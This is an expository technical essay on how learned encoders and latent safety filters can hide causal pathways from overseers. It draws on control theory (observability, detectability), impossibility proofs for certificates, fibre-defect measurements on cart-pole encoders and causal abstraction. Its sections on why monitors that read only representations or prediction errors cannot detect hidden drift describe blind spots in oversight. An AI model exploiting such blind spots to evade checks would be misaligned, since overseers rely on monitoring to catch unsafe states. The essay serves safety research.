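# Whether a Learned Encoder Can Hide Causal Pathways from an Overseer Who Sees Only Inputs and Outputs

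## The question and the terms it needs

An encoder is a function, usually learned from data, that maps a detailed description of a situation to a smaller one, called a representation or latent state. Learned encoders are used in image classifiers, language models and the software that controls robots. A robot may, for example, plan its movements with a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Encoders are useful because they discard detail, but this means that different situations can end up with the same representation, even when the difference between them determines whether an action is safe.

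The overseer is the person or program that judges whether such a system is safe or works as intended, often seeing only the system's inputs and outputs. The question is whether an encoder's compression can reliably hide from the overseer a causal pathway that matters for control.

### A boiler with four states

Imagine a boiler with two properties. Its water level is normal or low, and its pressure is safe or high, so it has four possible states. An encoder outputs only the water level. Four states become two codes, and the operator has three decisions to make:

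| Water level | Pressure | Code | Add water? | Open the relief valve? | Cut the burner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | safe | normal | no | no | no |
| normal | high | normal | no | yes | yes |
| low | safe | low | yes | no | yes |
| low | high | low | yes | yes | yes |

The code is enough to run the water pump, because both states behind each code call for the same pump setting. It is no use for the relief valve. The burner should shut off when the water is low or the pressure is high, so the code "low" is enough to shut it off, but when the code is "normal" the right setting still depends on the pressure.

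The *fibre* of a code $z$ under an encoder $E$ is the set of all states that $E$ maps to $z$, written $E^{-1}(z) = \{x : E(x) = z\}$. The fibre of "normal" holds two states, one with safe pressure and one with high pressure. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, call a fibre contaminated for an action if the action is safe from one state in it and unsafe from another. Any rule that uses only the code must treat those two states alike, so it is wrong about at least one of them, however elaborate it is. Such a rule can be right about every state only if the right answer is the same for all states within each fibre.

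An operator who knows that the code omits the pressure can prevent an explosion by opening the relief valve as a precaution, though this wastes steam. Mootz and colleagues measure the corresponding loss in a simulated robot task, where a filter that almost never lets a dangerous action through also blocks safe actions it cannot distinguish from dangerous ones. But the precaution depends on knowing that the fibre is contaminated. An operator who has never heard of pressure sees a steady "normal" and has no reason to open the valve.

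Whether a representation is good enough therefore depends on the decision it is used for. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, call a representation sufficient if an agent can learn and represent the best policy from it. They found that two popular training objectives can produce insufficient representations under mild assumptions. By this definition, the water-level code is sufficient for the pump but not for the valve.

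### Pathways and interventions

Pressure matters to the operator because a hotter burner raises it and high pressure can burst the shell. A chain like this, in which a change in one variable alters the next, is a *causal pathway*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* starts from the commonsense idea that people can potentially use causal relationships to manipulate and control things. This sense of causation matters for the boiler because an operator who does not know of the pathway from burner to shell cannot use the burner to protect the shell.

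To *intervene* on a variable is to override whatever normally sets its value while leaving every other mechanism unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of meat cooking on a gas grill with the gas on high. If somebody forces the flame to low by some separate means, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high, because the intervention changes the flame's effects and not its causes. On the boiler, a thermostat normally sets the burner, so an engineer who wires the burner to full power has intervened on it. Reading in the logbook that the burner ran at full power on Tuesday is only an observation, and the thermostat may have turned the burner up because the day was cold.

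### Two places for the encoder

In one setting, the overseer sees the world only through the encoder's output. The boiler's operator sits in a control room with a screen that shows only codes. This hides facts about the boiler itself, namely its pressure and how that pressure leads to a burst. Safety filters for robots are in the same position when they check a planned action against the encoder's representation instead of the physical scene.

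In the other setting, the encoder sits inside the system under test. Say the boiler has an automatic alarm, and a safety inspector who can read both gauges has to approve it. Inside the alarm, an encoder first reduces the two gauge readings to the water level. The inspector may know everything about the boiler and still not find out that the alarm depends on the wrong gauge.

That mistake can last a long time. Suppose that in ten years of records the pressure was high on exactly the days when the water was low. An alarm that responds to low water would have rung on the same days as one that responds to high pressure. The two accounts of the alarm are *observationally equivalent*, which means that passive observation cannot distinguish them. But they predict different results if an engineer raises the pressure while the water is at its normal level. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among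 Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives the general reason. Interventions create inputs that never occur in observational data, so models that match on every record can still differ under intervention.

### Three levels of access

How much an overseer can discover depends on what the overseer is allowed to do. Under *passive observation*, the overseer has a record of inputs and outputs, such as the ten-year logbook, but chose none of the inputs. With *black-box access*, the overseer can choose the inputs. The inspector may feed the alarm any pair of gauge readings and note whether it rings, but may not open the casing. With *white-box access*, the overseer can also read and change the weights and internal activations.

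Black-box access settles whatever the logbook left open about the alarm, because there are only four pairs of readings to try. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and argues that auditors need at least that much, partly because it lets them examine a system prospectively. Real systems have far more possible inputs than the alarm. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that sampling cannot cover such a large space efficiently, so the results are sensitive to the techniques an evaluator uses. They also report that outside evaluators of leading AI models often get only black-box access, and have days to use it when weeks would be better. Between black-box and white-box access they place a grey-box level,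 which gives partial access, such as output probabilities or some activations.

The same levels of access apply to the operator who looks through the encoder, but the outcome is different. If the pressure in this boiler never affects the water level, the operator can turn the burner up and down at will and the codes will be the same at safe and high pressure, so being able to choose inputs does not help. White-box access to the encoder would usefully show that the code does not depend on the pressure reading, but it would not reveal the pressure. For that, the operator needs a gauge or an encoder that keeps the gauge's reading.

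Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, formally distinguish between watching a system and choosing its inputs. They count two starting states as indistinguishable if both produce the same representations for all time under the controller in use. An older, stronger definition requires equal outputs under every input a controller could apply. Two states can therefore look the same to a passive observer merely because the controller never applies the input that would distinguish them. An overseer who could apply that input would tell them apart.

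White-box access also has limits. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine neuroscientists who could record and alter any neural activity in a brain, and note that many authors have argued good explanations would still be far off. Researchers who study artificial networks already have nearly this much access. They still need to find an abstraction, a simpler description that ignores some internal distinctions but still gets the effects of interventions right.

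### What "systematically" means

The claim at issue concerns *systematic* concealment, which follows from the training objective or the structure of the system, recurs when the encoder is retrained, and does not shrink with more data of the same kind. Any encoder can also lose information by chance, but retraining or a larger dataset may recover it.

Many world models are trained to predict their next representation from the current one. If the boiler's encoder is trained this way and outputs only the water level, its predictions can be perfect as long as the level doesn't depend on the pressure, and including the pressure could not improve the score. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, proved a similar result for linear systems with unstable modes, which are directions of motion in which a small disturbance grows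 unless a controller corrects it. Their training objective has a second term that discourages the encoder from mapping everything to a single point. They showed that both terms can reach their minimum while the encoder drops every unstable mode. This can happen even with very little compression, so limited capacity is not the cause. The proof establishes that training can end this way for some systems and data, but experiments are needed to show whether it does so consistently.

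A system's structure can hide causal pathways even when nothing went wrong in training. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues construct a system in which the model predicts the representation without error and the representation never changes, while the physical state drifts without limit into danger. No monitor that reads only the representation and the control inputs can detect the drift. Whether a system can fail this way depends largely on detectability, the property that every part of the state that is invisible in the outputs decays on its own.

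More data of the same kind do not help either. For causal models with on/off variables, Khanzadeh and colleagues give a lower bound on the error of any learner that only observes. In the worst case, its expected rate of wrong predictions about interventions is at least half the largest disagreement between any two models that fit the data. More records can change this bound only if they contain new configurations. Ten more years of the same logbook would not help the inspector decide between the competing explanations, but a single day with normal water and high pressure would.

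This can all happen without anyone intending it. An engineer who wanted the alarm to miss high pressure could have built the same encoder on purpose, and from outside it would behave exactly like the accidental one.

### Information lost and information unread

The operator may not know the pressure for different reasons, which call for different repairs. One possible reason is that the boiler has no pressure gauge. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a physical test of a similar case, in which a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. A safety filter with only a colour camera failed to prevent overheating in 85 per cent of its trials. With an infrared camera as well, the filter lifted the pan in time in all 20. The colour images carried some information,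 since hot wax visibly melts, but a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one fact out of a representation, accounted for only about 22 per cent of the uncertainty about safety from them, against 80 per cent from the infrared images. Kim and colleagues call the missing temperature an "unknown unknown". A learned representation may not include temperature at all, whereas the designer of a hand-built model would have listed it as a variable, and the software could at least have tracked how uncertain its value was.

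The encoder may also drop a reading that the gauge does supply. In their study of conservatism, Mootz and colleagues simulated a ball in a maze and made 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where a block sits, so that the same push is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other. The camera image shows the block, but a filter using the world model's representation classified both scenes in every pair the same way. A filter using a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, classified both scenes correctly in 86 per cent of the pairs. A second encoder can therefore recover information that the first one dropped, but not information that the camera missed. The world model came from a single training run, so the experiment shows that this loss can occur but not that it would recur in other runs.

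The reading may also be in the representation without anyone extracting it. Toso and colleagues tried to balance a pole on a moving cart using world models trained with the standard objective. A controller that relied on a local linear approximation of the learned dynamics failed in all ten trials, but a planner that searched over many simulated action sequences succeeded in all ten with the same models. The representation therefore held enough information to keep the pole up, but the first controller could not use it. An overseer with white-box access could find the information in a case like this. If the encoder has dropped the information, the overseer cannot recover it from the representation and would do better to go back to the raw input.

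### The claim in testable form

Whether a pathway is hidden depends on which interventions the overseer may perform and which variables the overseer can observe. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) defines two causal models as equivalent, relative to a family of interventions and a set of observables, if every intervention in the family gives the observables the same distribution in both models.

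To apply this to the boiler, we compare it with a second boiler that is identical except that its burner has no effect on the pressure. If the operator's codes have the same distribution for both boilers under every burner setting, the pathway from burner to pressure is invisible to that operator. If the operator could also observe a pressure gauge, the two boilers would be distinguishable. A single permitted intervention that distinguishes the two models refutes a claim of invisibility, but establishing the claim requires a proof that no such intervention exists. The question is then for which systems, encoders and kinds of access a causal pathway relevant to control stays invisible.

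## What control theory proves about variables an encoder drops

In control engineering, a sensor reduces the full state of a machine to a few numbers, so it is a hand-designed encoder in the sense used here. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, asked how much of a machine an experimenter can work out from its inputs and outputs alone. His answer covers linear systems, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables and the inputs.

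Call a state variable controllable if the inputs can steer it, and observable if the outputs depend on it, directly or through other variables. Kalman proved that suitable coordinates divide any linear system into four parts, one for each combination of these two properties. Now suppose the experimenter starts the system from rest, gives each input in turn a short, sharp kick and records the outputs. For a linear system this record fixes the response from rest to every other input as well. Kalman's main theorem is that the record determines the part that is both controllable and observable, and nothing else. The rest of the system could be absent, or could be running away, and the record would be the same. (E. F. Moore had already proved a counterpart for machines with finitely many states, as Kalman pointed out.)

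### A hidden variable that grows

Take two state variables with one input $u$, and let the output be $x_1$ alone:

$$\dot x_1 = -2x_1 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u.$$

The dot means rate of change. Without input, $x_1$ shrinks towards zero and $x_2$ doubles about every 0.7 seconds. If both start at zero and $u$ stays at 1, the solutions are $x_1 = (1 - e^{-2t})/2$ and $x_2 = e^{t} - 1$. After 5 seconds, the output is within a ten-thousandth of 0.5 and $x_2$ is about 147. After 10 seconds, the output is still about 0.5 and $x_2$ is about 22,000.

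The overseer could not learn more about $x_2$ by choosing a different input, because $x_2$ does not appear in the equation for $x_1$. The input still affects $x_2$, so $x_2$ is controllable but not observable. In the Stanford lecture notes *Kalman canonical form*, Lall works through almost the same pair of equations and calls the growing motion a hidden mode. A mode is a pattern of motion that grows or shrinks at its own rate.

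In this example, it is clear from the equations that $x_2$ does not affect the output. Kalman gives a less obvious case with three state variables, where the output is a weighted sum of two of them. Both contain the same unstable mode, but their weighted contributions cancel. Simplifying the formula from input to output leaves a second-order formula that appears stable.

An engineer who knows both equations above, and knows that the system started at rest, can calculate the 147 without a sensor. But the calculation depends on the starting value. If $x_2$ starts at $-1$ instead of 0, it stays at $-1$ for as long as $u$ is 1, and the output is the same. Any error in the starting value grows like $e^t$, so an error of 0.001 becomes 0.15 after 5 seconds and 22 after 10. The engineer cannot use the output to correct this error.

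Hidden growth tends to become visible eventually, because no real machine is exactly linear. Kalman describes an analog computer whose wiring includes a redundant unstable part. Electrical noise disturbs that part, and the disturbance grows unnoticed until a component leaves its linear range and the computer stops working. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, calls such cases "hidden instabilities" and warns that large hidden variables can make neglected couplings significant or physically damage the system. This is a poor way for an overseer to discover hidden growth, since the damage may be the first sign.

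### What a weak sensor changes

Now add a sensor that picks up $x_2$ with a gain of 0.01, so that the output becomes $y = x_1 + 0.01x_2$. In the same run the output after 5 seconds is 1.97 instead of 0.5. The overseer can also recover $x_2$ exactly, at least on paper. The output changes at the rate $\dot y = -2x_1 + 0.01x_2 + 1.01u$, and adding $2y$ to both sides removes $x_1$:

$$x_2 = \frac{\dot y + 2y - 1.01u}{0.03}.$$

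Dividing by 0.03 multiplies any measurement error in the numerator by about 33, and a weaker sensor makes this worse. Suppose the overseer notices a departure from the expected output only once it exceeds 0.05. With a gain of 0.01, $x_2$ has reached 5 by then, which takes 1.8 seconds. With a gain of 0.0001, $x_2$ has reached 500, which takes 6.2 seconds. Both sensors make $x_2$ fully visible in theory, but if the machine breaks when $x_2$ passes 100, only the stronger one gives a warning in time.

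### Observable and detectable

A system is *observable* if no two different starting states produce the same outputs under the same input. For a linear system $\dot x = Ax + Bu$ with output $y = Cx$ and $n$ state variables, there is a simple test. Stack the matrices $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ on top of each other; the system is observable exactly when the stack has rank $n$. For the example without and with the extra sensor, the stacks are

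$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.01 \\ -2 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The column of zeros on the left belongs to $x_2$. That matrix has rank 1, and the other has rank 2.

An overseer often needs only *detectability*, a weaker property than observability, because a hidden variable that decays to zero on its own does little harm. *From detectability of abstract linear systems to exponential output-to-state stability and back* (Chen, Mironchenko and Wirth, 2026) gives two definitions that are equivalent for linear systems with finitely many state variables. Under the first, a system is detectable if at least its unstable modes are observable. Under the second, it is detectable if a zero output implies that the state converges to zero. If a system is detectable, an engineer can build an observer, a software copy of the system that uses the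 real outputs to keep correcting its estimate of the state, so that the error in the estimate shrinks exponentially.

Changing one sign in the example shows the difference. If $\dot x_2 = -x_2 + u$, then $x_2$ is still invisible in the output, but trajectories from different starting values now converge, so a simulation that starts from a wrong guess approaches the true value.

| Equation for $x_2$ | Output | Observable? | Detectable? | Error of 1 in the starting guess, after 5 s, if uncorrected |
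|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\dot x_2 = x_2 + u$ | $x_1$ | no | no | 148 |
| $\dot x_2 = -x_2 + u$ | $x_1$ | no | yes | 0.007 |
| $\dot x_2 = x_2 + u$ | $x_1 + 0.01x_2$ | yes | yes | 148, but the output reveals it |

For nonlinear systems, control theorists use a property called output-to-state stability. It bounds the size of the state at every moment by the sum of a term that depends on the starting state and fades with time, and a term that depends on the largest output so far. Chen and colleagues proved that this property and the older definitions differ for some linear systems with infinitely many dimensions, but agree if the unstable part has finitely many.

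Some ordinary engineering choices can destroy observability. Kalman notes that this can happen when readings are taken at fixed intervals that match the system's rhythm. A pendulum photographed once per swing is always in the same place in the photographs, so its speed can't be determined from them. Gilbert proved that two systems connected in series can hide a variable even if each is observable on its own. An encoder that receives sensor readings is in series with the sensors, so an overseer who checks each separately can't conclude that the combination is observable.

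### A system for which no certificate exists

Kalman's theorem concerns what an experimenter can learn about a system. A safety filter on a learned representation raises a narrower question, because the filter only has to determine whether the state is safe, not reconstruct all of it. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues ask when a guarantee about the representation also holds for the physical system, and their answer depends on detectability.

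Their example again has two variables, and an encoder that keeps only one, so the representation is $z = x_1$:

$$\dot x_1 = c\,x_2 + u \quad\text{and}\quad \dot x_2 = -a\,x_2 + b\,x_1.$$

The hidden variable $x_2$ is stable if $a > 0$ and unstable if $a < 0$. The constant $c$ measures how much $x_2$ affects the representation, and it is zero in the proof. The function $h(x) = (1 - x_1) - \ell x_2$, with $\ell > 0$, measures true safety, and the state is safe as long as $h(x) \ge 0$.

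A *certificate*, in their definition, is a function $\phi$ of the representation that never exceeds the true safety value $h$, so $\phi(E(x)) \le h(x)$ for every state $x$ the system can reach. If $\phi(E(x)) \ge 0$, then $x$ is safe. Since $\phi(E(x))$ is the same for every state in a fibre, it can be at most the safety value of the least safe reachable state in that fibre.

The proof compares two runs in which $a$ is negative and the controller applies no input. Both start with $x_1 = 0$, so the representation stays at 0. In the first run, $x_2$ also starts at 0 and stays there, so $h = 1$ throughout. In the second, $x_2$ starts at a small positive value $g_0$ and grows without limit as $x_2 = g_0 e^{-at}$, which drives $h$ to minus infinity. For example, with $a = -1$, $\ell = 0.5$ and $g_0 = 0.01$, the system becomes unsafe after 5.3 seconds, and $h$ is about $-109$ after 10 seconds.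 A certificate's value at $z = 0$ would have to lie below every value of $h$ in these runs, and no finite number does.

This result follows because the dropped variable is invisible in the representation, it is unstable, and true safety is unbounded below along the reachable part of the fibre. Mootz and colleagues prove that such a system can exist, and its failure does not come from a badly trained encoder or an inaccurate model. How often learned encoders meet these conditions is a separate empirical question.

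### Why a better monitor does not help

A monitor that tracks the representation $z$ and the input $u$ as the system runs cannot distinguish the safe run from the unsafe one. Its output is a function of the history of $z$ and $u$, which is identical in both runs. Mootz and colleagues state this for every causal function, meaning every function that uses only the past and present, so more memory or a larger neural network would not help. A monitor that raises the alarm in the unsafe run would also stop the safe one.

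The corollary applies to prediction error, a signal that current safety filters rely on. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a filter that compares the representation the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the next observation, and becomes more cautious as the gap grows. They tested it on a simulated car crossing a slippery patch, where the car travels 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The prediction error rose on the patch, and the filter steered the car clear of an obstacle. Disagreement among several predictors, an older warning signal, stayed low everywhere. Prediction error works here because the camera shows the car's position, so the slip changes the representation. In the system of the impossibility proof, the model $\dot z = u$ is exactly right and the prediction error is zero throughout, so a filter that relies on this error would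 be least cautious while $x_2$ diverged.

As with the boiler's pressure, only a separate measurement of $x_2$ or a different encoder would expose the failure.

### What happens when one of the conditions fails

Suppose the hidden variable is invisible and unstable as before, but its effect on safety levels off. Mootz and colleagues replace $h$ with $(1 - x_1) - \ell\tanh(x_2)$. Since tanh never exceeds 1, $x_2$ can reduce safety by at most $\ell$, however large it becomes. Then $\phi(z) = (1 - z) - \ell$ is a certificate. With $\ell = 0.5$, a controller that keeps $z$ at or below 0.5 keeps the system safe without knowing anything about $x_2$. However, it must also avoid the region between 0.5 and 1, where many states are safe. The boiler operator of the previous section likewise gives up some safe operation by opening the relief valve as a precaution. A hidden, unstable variable therefore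 makes failure possible, but failure is unavoidable only if the harm the variable can do is unlimited.

If $c$ is not zero, $x_2$ affects how the representation changes, so the overseer can solve for it as $x_2 = (\dot z - u)/c$. Dividing by a small $c$ amplifies noise, as with the weak sensor. If instead $a$ is positive, $x_2$ stays bounded as long as $x_1$ does, and a cautious certificate can cover the worst value within those bounds.

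A measure of how much information a representation holds, such as the probe that Kim and colleagues used for the temperature of the wax, can miss a difference that the control analysis shows. Two representations may lack the same amount of information about safety but need different safety margins. If the missing variable settles down by itself, a finite margin makes up for the loss, but if it grows without limit, there may be no margin large enough.

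### The guarantee when the hidden part is bounded

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, had already proved a theorem that extends guarantees about a representation to the physical system. Verifying a controller for a system with many variables is often computationally infeasible, and they wanted to make it easier by using a smaller representation. They also warned that a representation can settle to zero while the physical state does not, because any encoder with fewer outputs than inputs has directions along which its output barely changes. Their safety theorem requires that no unsafe state map to a code in the certified region. In the impossible system, every code has at least one unsafe state that maps to it, so no code qualifies and the theorem does not apply. Mootz and colleagues reused the part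 of the theorem that deals with model error and added a second margin for what the encoder cannot distinguish.

The argument starts from a *barrier*, a function $\phi$ of the representation that the controller tries to keep at or above zero. The controller must act so that, according to the model, $\phi$ falls no faster than $\alpha\phi$, where $\alpha$ is a chosen rate. This limit shrinks as $\phi$ approaches zero, so $\phi$ never becomes negative.

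The model may mispredict how the representation moves. Let $\gamma$ be the largest error in that predicted motion, and let $L$ be the steepest slope of $\phi$. The error can then make $\phi$ fall faster than predicted, by at most $L\gamma$. When $\phi$ is below zero, the speed limit forces it back up, and the two effects balance at $\phi = -L\gamma/\alpha$. If $\phi$ starts above this level, it stays above it. The margin for model error is therefore $\sigma_\gamma = L\gamma/\alpha$.

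So far the guarantee covers only $\phi$. To reach true safety, choose one reachable reference state $x_z$ in each fibre. The *fibre defect* is the furthest that true safety can fall below its value at the reference state:

$$D(z) = \sup_x \,\bigl[h(x_z) - h(x)\bigr],$$

where $x$ ranges over the reachable states in the fibre of $z$. States safer than the reference do not count against it. On the boiler, take the safe-pressure state as the reference for the code "normal". The defect is then the loss of safety between that state and the highest pressure the boiler can reach while the code remains "normal". If safety is the same throughout a fibre, the defect is zero, however much else the encoder has dropped.

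The designer must also calibrate the barrier, by making sure that $\phi(z) \le h(x_z)$ at each reference state. Write $\bar D$ for the largest defect over all reachable fibres. If $\bar D$ is finite, the theorem gives, at every time $t$,

$$h(x(t)) \;\ge\; \phi(z(t)) - D(z(t)) \;\ge\; -(\sigma_\gamma + \bar D).$$

This floor is a negative number, so by itself it only limits how unsafe the system can become. To guarantee safety, the designer has to build the margins into the barrier. If $\sigma_\gamma$ is 0.05 and $\bar D$ is 0.4, the filter should enforce $\phi - 0.45$ instead of $\phi$. Model error can then lower $\phi$ to 0.4 at worst, and the fibre defect can remove at most that 0.4. The designer must recheck the speed limit for the shifted barrier, and there may be no controller that can meet it.

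Mootz and colleagues give a sufficient condition, based on the hidden dynamics, for the defect to be finite. Suppose any two hidden states with the same representation approach each other at a rate of at least $a$, the rest of the system pushes on them with strength at most $\kappa$, and they start within a distance $V_0$ of zero. Then they remain within $V_0 + \kappa/a$ of zero. If safety also changes at a limited rate along the fibre, the defect has a finite bound. This bound grows as $a$ shrinks, so it can be large for a hidden variable that is stable but settles slowly.

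### The exact condition for linear systems

Mootz and colleagues call the safety function $h$ of a linear system *safety-detectable* if it does not depend on any hidden unstable direction, meaning a direction of the state space that never shows up in the representation and along which motion grows. In symbols, the gradient $w$ of $h$ must have a zero component $w_u$ along these directions. They prove that if $h$ is safety-detectable, every calibrated barrier carries over with a finite margin, and that otherwise no continuous certificate exists.

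The result requires that the safety function is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), the visible part of the state stays bounded, the starting states form a bounded set, and no hidden mode is exactly on the border between growth and decay. The negative half also requires some room around one of the starting states, and a run from that state that does not become safer without limit.

In the worked example, $x_2$ is hidden and unstable, so the system is not detectable. A certificate can still exist if safety means keeping $x_1$ below 1, because the condition then holds, but none exists if safety means keeping $x_2$ below 100. The condition is weaker than ordinary detectability because it covers only the directions that affect safety. It corresponds to a known property, functional detectability, which *Unified Eigenvalue-Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear Systems* (2026)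 defines for a chosen combination of state variables. When that combination is the whole state, functional detectability becomes ordinary detectability.

The negative half of the proof also rules out better control as a workaround. For any run, two others can start slightly to either side of it along a hidden unstable direction that affects safety. All three have the same representation, so the controller gives them the same input. Their differences then grow exactly as they would with no controller, and at any moment one of the two added runs is less safe than the original by the full amount of the growth. A controller that remembers the entire history of the representation does no better, because the three histories are identical.

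In a linear system, if one input distinguishes two states, every input does. An overseer with black-box access who already knows the equations therefore learns no more about the hidden state by choosing inputs than by watching the inputs and outputs. In a nonlinear system, some inputs may distinguish states that others don't, so choosing inputs can help.

An engineer can check the linear condition with one matrix decomposition and one multiplication before training a controller. But the check requires the equations of the physical system, and nobody has those in usable form for a robot that learns from camera images.

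### A barrier that stays at 0.5

Mootz and colleagues illustrate the theory by varying the stability of the hidden variable in their two-variable system. They set $b = 1$, $\ell = 0.5$ and $u = 0$, fix the representation at 0.5, and let $x_2$ start anywhere between $-0.5$ and 0.8. The barrier $\phi(z) = 1 - z$ satisfies the speed limit, and the model of the representation is exact. The barrier stays at 0.5 for every value of $a$.

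Meanwhile $x_2$ moves towards $0.5/a$. The largest value it can take or approach is therefore 0.8 or $0.5/a$, whichever is greater, and true safety is $0.5 - 0.5x_2$. These formulas give the following values, with $x_2 = 0$ as the reference state:

| $a$ | Barrier | Worst $x_2$ | Fibre defect | Worst true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
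| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 0 or less | 0.5 | unlimited | infinite | unlimited fall |

True safety reaches zero at $a = 0.5$, where the hidden variable is still stable. Detectability ensures that the loss is finite, but a finite loss can still be large enough to make the system unsafe. At $a = 0.25$ a valid certificate exists, but its value at this representation can be no higher than $-0.5$. The barrier of 0.5 is wrong because it doesn't subtract the fibre defect, whose size can't be determined from the representation.

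### Encoders for a pole on a cart

The same work then uses a standard test problem, a simulated cart that balances a pole by moving along a track. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. Safety means staying within 2 metres of the centre, with $h = 1$ at the centre and $h = 0$ at the ends.

The first encoder is hand-made and keeps only the two pole variables. In two runs, the pole starts with the same small tilt, but one cart starts at rest in the centre and the other starts 1.5 metres from the centre, moving at 0.5 metres per second. The representations and prediction errors are identical throughout, yet the first cart leaves one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the second leaves the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. Dropping the cart variables does not reduce prediction accuracy because the pole's motion does not depend on where the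 cart is. The hidden motion is a steady drift rather than exponential growth, a borderline case that the linear theorem excludes. The proof therefore uses the fibre, the set of states that share a representation, directly. A cart rolling along under an upright pole produces the same representation forever and can travel any distance, so no certificate can exist.

The experiment with learned encoders used small neural networks that compress the four state variables to two numbers. The plain encoders were trained to predict how the representation changes over time and to imitate an expert controller. The others had an additional training term, a safety readout, which required a linear map to recover the cart's position from the representation. There were 30 encoders of each type, trained with matching random seeds on the same 40 runs of the expert. The comparison excludes one plain encoder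 that let the cart leave the track in a later trial.

Both versions imitated the expert equally well, down to the noise in the data. The model error averaged 0.96 for the plain encoders and 1.29 for those with the readout, with heavily overlapping ranges. The estimated fibre defects of the two groups did not overlap, and the median was 0.803 for the plain encoders and 0.032 for those with the readout. Since $h$ is at most 1, a defect of 0.8 removes most of the available safety margin. In the worst cases, a cart near the centre and a cart about 1.5 metres away had nearly the same representation. The typical error in reading the position from a plain encoder was only 0.14 metres, so an overseer who checked average accuracy would have missed how bad the worst cases were.

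Finally, they checked whether the two margins left room for a guarantee. If the margins exceed the highest value the barrier can reach, the bound is vacuous because it certifies no state. At a rate of $\alpha = 4$, the estimated bound was non-vacuous for 29 of the 30 encoders with the safety readout and for none of the 29 plain encoders. At $\alpha = 1$, it was non-vacuous for only 3 of the 30 with the readout. It was vacuous for all the plain encoders at every rate they tried.

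The defect was large in every plain encoder across seeds, as one would expect if the concealment were systematic. The training objective did not require the encoder to keep the cart's position, and retraining did not restore it. But the comparison does not measure how safely the encoders behave. Of the 60 encoders, 59 kept the cart on the track, including the 29 for which no bound was possible. In one run with the excluded encoder, the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier value was still 0.26.

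Mootz and colleagues list several limits. They never built a working safety filter from the theory. Their encoders are small and take the true physical state as input. They were trained using true states, the rates of change of those states, and an expert with access to everything, none of which is available to a world model that learns from images. The theory covers smooth encoders without memory, whereas many world models have memory or use discrete codes. Both margins are estimated from sampled states, so they can help a designer diagnose an encoder but cannot certify it. The impossibility result applies only when a direction is exactly hidden. A learned encoder will often retain a little information about that direction, and how much time and precision an observer would then need is an open question.

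### Measuring the loss without the true state

An overseer who has only the representation can't compute the fibre defect, because that requires the true state. In their later study of conservatism, Mootz and colleagues replace the fibre defect with a quantity that requires only logged actions and a record of which ones led to an unrecoverable state. They sort the log into cells of similar representations and similar actions. The quantity, called the *overlap*, is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one dangerous action.

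If a filter makes one decision per cell and lets through no dangerous action in the log, it must refuse every cell that contains a dangerous action, including the safe actions in that cell. If a cell holds 90 safe actions and one dangerous action, the filter refuses all 91. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse. When the log records only "safe" or "unsafe", the overlap can still rank encoders but the fibre defect cannot, because a single mixed fibre raises the defect to its maximum of one.

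They also show that a designer can limit missed dangers on any representation, even a poor one. The designer scores a set of known dangerous actions and sets the filter's threshold so that a new dangerous action from the same distribution gets through with at most a chosen probability. With a worse representation, the filter typically refuses more safe actions, but the limit on misses stays the same. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the limit is an average over actions like those in the calibration set, and it bounds the probability of leaving the safe region only if a backup controller can recover from the state in which each action is proposed. Both the overlap and the threshold also require labelled outcomes. If the log contains no example of the hidden variable causing harm, the overlap can be zero even for an encoder that drops that variable.

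## What causal theory proves about summaries

The control theory above deals mainly with variables that an encoder drops. An encoder can also merge variables, as a thermometer merges the motions of many gas particles into one number. Only some merged numbers support correct reasoning about cause and effect, and causal theory gives a precise condition for which ones do.

### Two routes to the same answer

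Suppose an engineer wants to know how heating a sealed flask of gas will change its pressure. The engineer could use a large model to work out how the heat changes the motion of every particle and then compute the pressure from those motions, or use a small model that contains only temperature and pressure. The small model is a *causal abstraction* of the large one if both give the same answer for every intervention under consideration, so that intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening.

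Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, write the condition as a single equation:

$$\tau\bigl(\mathrm{Solve}(M_i)\bigr) = \mathrm{Solve}\bigl(M^*_{\omega(i)}\bigr).$$

$M$ is the detailed model and $M^*$ is the small one. The map $\tau$ turns detailed states into summaries, so it is an encoder. $M_i$ is the detailed model after intervention $i$, and "Solve" gives the values its variables take. The map $\omega$ translates each detailed intervention into one on the small model, for instance "speed up these particles" into "raise the temperature to 60 °C".

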